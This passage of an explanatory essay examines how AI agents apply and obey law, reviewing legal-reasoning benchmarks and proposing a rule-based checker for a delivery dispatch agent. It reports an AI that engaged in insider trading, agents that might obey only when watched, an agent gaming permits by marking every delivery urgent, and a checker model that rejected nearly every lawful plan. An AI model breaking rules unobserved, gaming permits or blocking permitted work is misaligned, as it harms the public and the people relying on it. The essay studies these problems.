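Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum standard. The law does not address many moral questions, and breaking it is sometimes right. A robot that swerves into the square to avoid a child may have a defence of necessity. In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), the robot can rely on that defence only if someone has encoded it as an exception. A language model might recognise the defence without such an encoding, but it might also wrongly treat any late delivery as a necessity.

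Agents may also change the law they are supposed to follow. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to use contracts and courts, and then to help write, interpret and enforce legal rules. Alignment would then have to keep up with laws that the agents themselves help change. The 2005 definition of a normative multi-agent system already allowed for this by requiring the system to specify how far agents may change the norms.

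### How well models apply legal rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can apply rules correctly. In each of its 6,232 tasks, the model receives some rules, the facts of a case and a question. It may have to calculate someone's US federal income tax or an airline's baggage fees, answer a yes-or-no question about state housing law, or predict whether an immigration appeal succeeded. About 85% of the tasks concern housing law.

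The benchmark's name can mislead readers who know deontic logic. Dou and colleagues use "deontic reasoning" to mean applying explicit rules to facts. In one task, a model must decide whether Alice's total tax exemption for 2015 under section 151(a) is $4,000, which it can do without any concept of obligation. Each task's reference program is written in Prolog, like the nationality program, rather than in a deontic logic. The dispatch agent needs the skill that the benchmark tests, but a high score on the tax tasks would not show that the agent can handle a rule like R3, which applies after a violation.

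OpenAI's o3 achieved the best score in the main results for the hard tax calculations, 44.4%, by writing a Prolog program that a separate solver ran. The hard subset has only 35 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 60%. In an additional test, the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex reached 45.8%. Giving a model more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

These scores are low partly because of how the team chose the hard tasks. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Prolog for every problem twice, kept the problems where at least one attempt failed, and then had human reviewers remove unclear cases. The effect is visible in the true-or-false questions about tax law, where guessing would score about 50 because the measure gives both answers equal weight. GPT-5.2 scored 16 when it wrote Prolog without worked examples, though this is also because programs that would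 not run counted as wrong. Kimi K2, which had no part in the selection, scored 52.7. The hard subset is therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how often models get tax law wrong in general.

Dou and colleagues examined the errors in hard cases on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. In housing law, more than nine out of ten errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was getting the facts wrong, such as a person's filing status. In the baggage-fee cases, it was an arithmetic mistake or a misapplied threshold. A formal reasoner would not fix errors in choosing the rule or establishing the facts, because it takes both as given.

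For some tasks, the right answer is also unclear. The immigration tasks use the officials' actual decisions as the answers, so a model loses marks if it correctly applies the law to an appeal that the officials decided wrongly. Posner and Saran, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), raise the same issue for AI systems that act as judges. They ask whether researchers should measure such systems against human judges or against the formal law, and doubt that judges are always wrong when they depart from the formal law.

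### Letting a model search the statute

In the first experiments, the model received all the rules at once. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, instead put the rules in a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools, and let it run short programs for calculations. The table shows scores on the hard tax calculations with Terminus-KIRA, the set of tools that worked best for the strongest models.

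| Model | All rules in the prompt | Search tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

*DAR* concludes that the tools help frontier models and harm open-source ones. The table doesn't support that division, because Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2 are open models and both improved with the tools. Qwen3.5-397B had the best score of all. Model size seems to matter more, at least within the Qwen3.5 family.

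Each attempt was limited to ten minutes. With Terminus-KIRA, the open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts across all tasks, compared with under 2% for the others. Some of the drop for the smaller models may therefore reflect slow responses instead of poor reasoning. When Qwen3.5-35B used a different set of tools, Claude Code, it scored 37%, slightly more than it did without tools.

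Small changes in the set-up can affect scores more than the tools do. Without tools, GPT-5.1 scored 15.9% on the hard tax calculations in the first paper and 54.3% in the second, a difference more than twice its gain from searching. The second paper also left out housing law, where choosing the wrong rule was the main problem and searching might have helped most.

Both papers probably understate what current models can do. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, and developers have since released much stronger models. GPT-6 did well in the tax-form tests described earlier, but those tests used different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable.

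### The word "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested something closer to deontic logic, namely whether a model can tell that a sentence expresses an obligation. They took 445 sentences from a dataset about duties and 445 from a dataset of everyday situations, and presented them with and without words such as "must" and "should". The models had to say whether each sentence was deontic. These are the shares that GPT-4o labelled as deontic:

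| Sentences | Without such words | With them | With a negated form, such as "must not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About duties | 6% | 99% | 89% |
| Everyday situations | 2% | 98% | 98% |

GPT-4o seems to have relied almost entirely on the wording. People also responded to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding them raised the average human rating for everyday situations from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

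The question itself may invite this answer, since a linguist might well call "a picnic list should include sandwiches" deontic even though nobody has a duty to bring any. Park and colleagues therefore also asked whether a sentence was an obligation and whether it demanded compliance in all cases, and found the same pattern. Prompting the models to reason did not reliably help, since their output sometimes cited the word "must" as the reason a sentence had to be an obligation. Giving them examples that included the reasoning behind each answer worked better.

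The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The bias matters because, as Jones and Sergot warned, words like "must" are a poor guide to what a law requires. An agent with this bias could read a duty into the "shall be" of the British Nationality Act and overlook the prohibitions in the Italian criminal code. It could also treat a firm's instruction that "deliveries must arrive by noon" as being as binding as R1.

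### Knowing the law and obeying it

A model that can state exactly what the law requires may still break it. Kolt and colleagues note that most evaluations measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and few measure whether agents comply with the law while doing other work. A compliance test could involve having an agent build a website, then checking whether it filled the site with copyrighted pictures. Several compliance benchmarks exist, but they tend to cover narrow areas such as the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act.

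There is evidence that models break laws they could explain. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Scheurer and others in which an AI system engaged in insider trading. Every frontier model can presumably identify insider trading as illegal, so a better score on legal questions would not have prevented this.

Sachdeva and Kolt asked models about their attitudes to the law. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), they adapted the survey that the psychologist Tom Tyler had used in *Why People Obey the Law*. Tyler had considered four explanations for obedience: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of others, and a sense of obligation to obey the law as such. Sachdeva and Kolt put the questions to nine models in three studies:

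1. In the first, the models answered as human respondents. Their answers were mostly alike and close to the average person's in Tyler's research, but they differed sharply on the obligation to obey the law.
2. In the second, the researchers gave the models a background, such as a race or gender. This changed the answers substantially and sometimes produced stereotypes.
3. In the third, the models answered as AI systems about tasks they might actually perform. All of them reported near-complete compliance. Some expressed a strong sense of obligation to the law, while others were more neutral.

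These answers are self-reports, and a model's training may have taught it to give reassuring ones. The differences in the third study could still matter. A model that complies because it treats the law as binding might keep complying when nobody is watching, while one that complies to avoid sanctions might not. The first would be a law-following AI and the second a henchman, but the survey can't establish which a model is. To find out, researchers would have to put the same models in situations where breaking a rule would benefit them and detection is unlikely, and compare their conduct with their answers.

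To test the dispatch agent, the firm could simulate a day on which every robot is late and the square is the quickest route, and vary whether the agent's instructions mention cameras. If the agent sends robots across only when the instructions don't mention cameras, it understands R1 but weighs the possible penalty against the benefit of crossing. The firm would need to repeat the test many times, since a language model can respond differently to the same situation.

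### A model proposes and a rule base checks

A language model can misread or ignore a rule, so a builder may want a separate component to check its actions. This component could be a second language model, a formal reasoner or a combination of the two.

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, used only language models. Their system checks plans for handling personal data against Article 16 of Japan's data protection act, which forbids a business to use such data beyond the stated purpose without consent, with a few exceptions. One agent interprets the law, another assesses the business context, a third looks for risks, and a coordinator decides. All of them, and the single agent they were compared with, run on GPT-3.5-turbo.

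The team tested both versions on 200 invented cases, 50 of each type:

- Both versions detected every clear violation.
- The four-agent version recognised 90% of the clearly lawful plans and the single agent only 16%, because the single agent rejected nearly everything.
- On plans that went beyond the stated purpose but had consent, the four-agent version did 10 percentage points better.
- On borderline cases, it did no better than the single agent.

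Overall accuracy was 72% for the four agents and 51% for the single agent. Almost all of the improvement comes from the clearly lawful plans. These totals imply that the four agents got only about 49 of the 100 consent and borderline cases right, no better than chance. Checking took the four agents 9.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for the single agent. GPT-3.5-turbo is now a very old model, so the comparison between the two designs is more useful than the scores.

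The consent cases show what a formal rule base could add. A shortened encoding of Article 16 in DDL might look like this:

```
purpose:  beyond_purpose                      ⇒O ¬use
consent:  beyond_purpose, consent             ⇒P use
life:     protects_life, consent_difficult    ⇒P use

consent > purpose,  life > purpose
```

With these rules, a language model would only have to report whether the person had consented, and the reasoner would then work out whether the ban applies, always taking into account that consent lifts it. Borderline cases would remain hard because someone would still have to decide whether a use goes "beyond the purpose", which the encoding treats as a single atom.

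Nguyen and colleagues describe similar earlier systems. PROLEG, a Prolog-based framework for Japanese legal reasoning, separates rules from exceptions. One extension uses machine learning to extract the facts of a case from a text. Another gives a language model a diagram of the legal inference to guide its reasoning.

*DeonticBench* provides figures for a different combination, in which a model writes both the rules and the facts in Prolog and a solver works out the answer. The table compares this with direct answers on the hard subsets:

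| Task | Model | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog, after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | o3 | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| Tax owed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| Baggage fees | o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| Baggage fees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

A solver alone does not make a model reliable. Without examples, Prolog helped o3 with taxes but made every other result in the table worse. The comparison is somewhat biased against Prolog, since the team chose the hard tasks because models had failed at them when writing Prolog. One or two worked examples helped greatly with baggage fees. All the baggage cases use the same fee policy, so an example probably supplied most of the rules in Prolog, and the model had only to fill in the details of the passenger's bags. The tax cases also share a statute, but it is longer and different cases depend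 on different sections, which may be why examples did not help there.

This suggests that people should encode and check the rules once, and let the model supply only the facts of each case. A checked encoding also avoids the most common failure in these experiments, a program that runs but gives the wrong answer. A program that fails to run is less of a problem, because the system can pass the case to a person.

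The delivery firm could apply this design to its dispatch agent as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending a robot across the square at two o'clock.
2. A program turns the proposal into atoms. It takes "approved" and "closure" from the council's register, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.
3. A DDL reasoner applies R1 to R6.
4. If the action is forbidden, the system blocks it and returns the rule to the agent, which can plan another route. If two duties conflict and nobody has ranked them, the system asks a person.

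The robot arm that checked whether its pushes were legal worked in much the same way, but with a world model instead of a language model. Experience with it suggests that wrong atoms will cause more trouble than the legal reasoning. The arm could only move a cube around a small grid, whereas a language-model agent can send any email and fill in any form, so no list of atoms will cover everything it might do. The reasoner would also miss the loophole from the previous section, in which an agent gets valid permits by marking every delivery as urgent. To prevent this, the firm needs an agent that has also read the law on false statements and obeys it.
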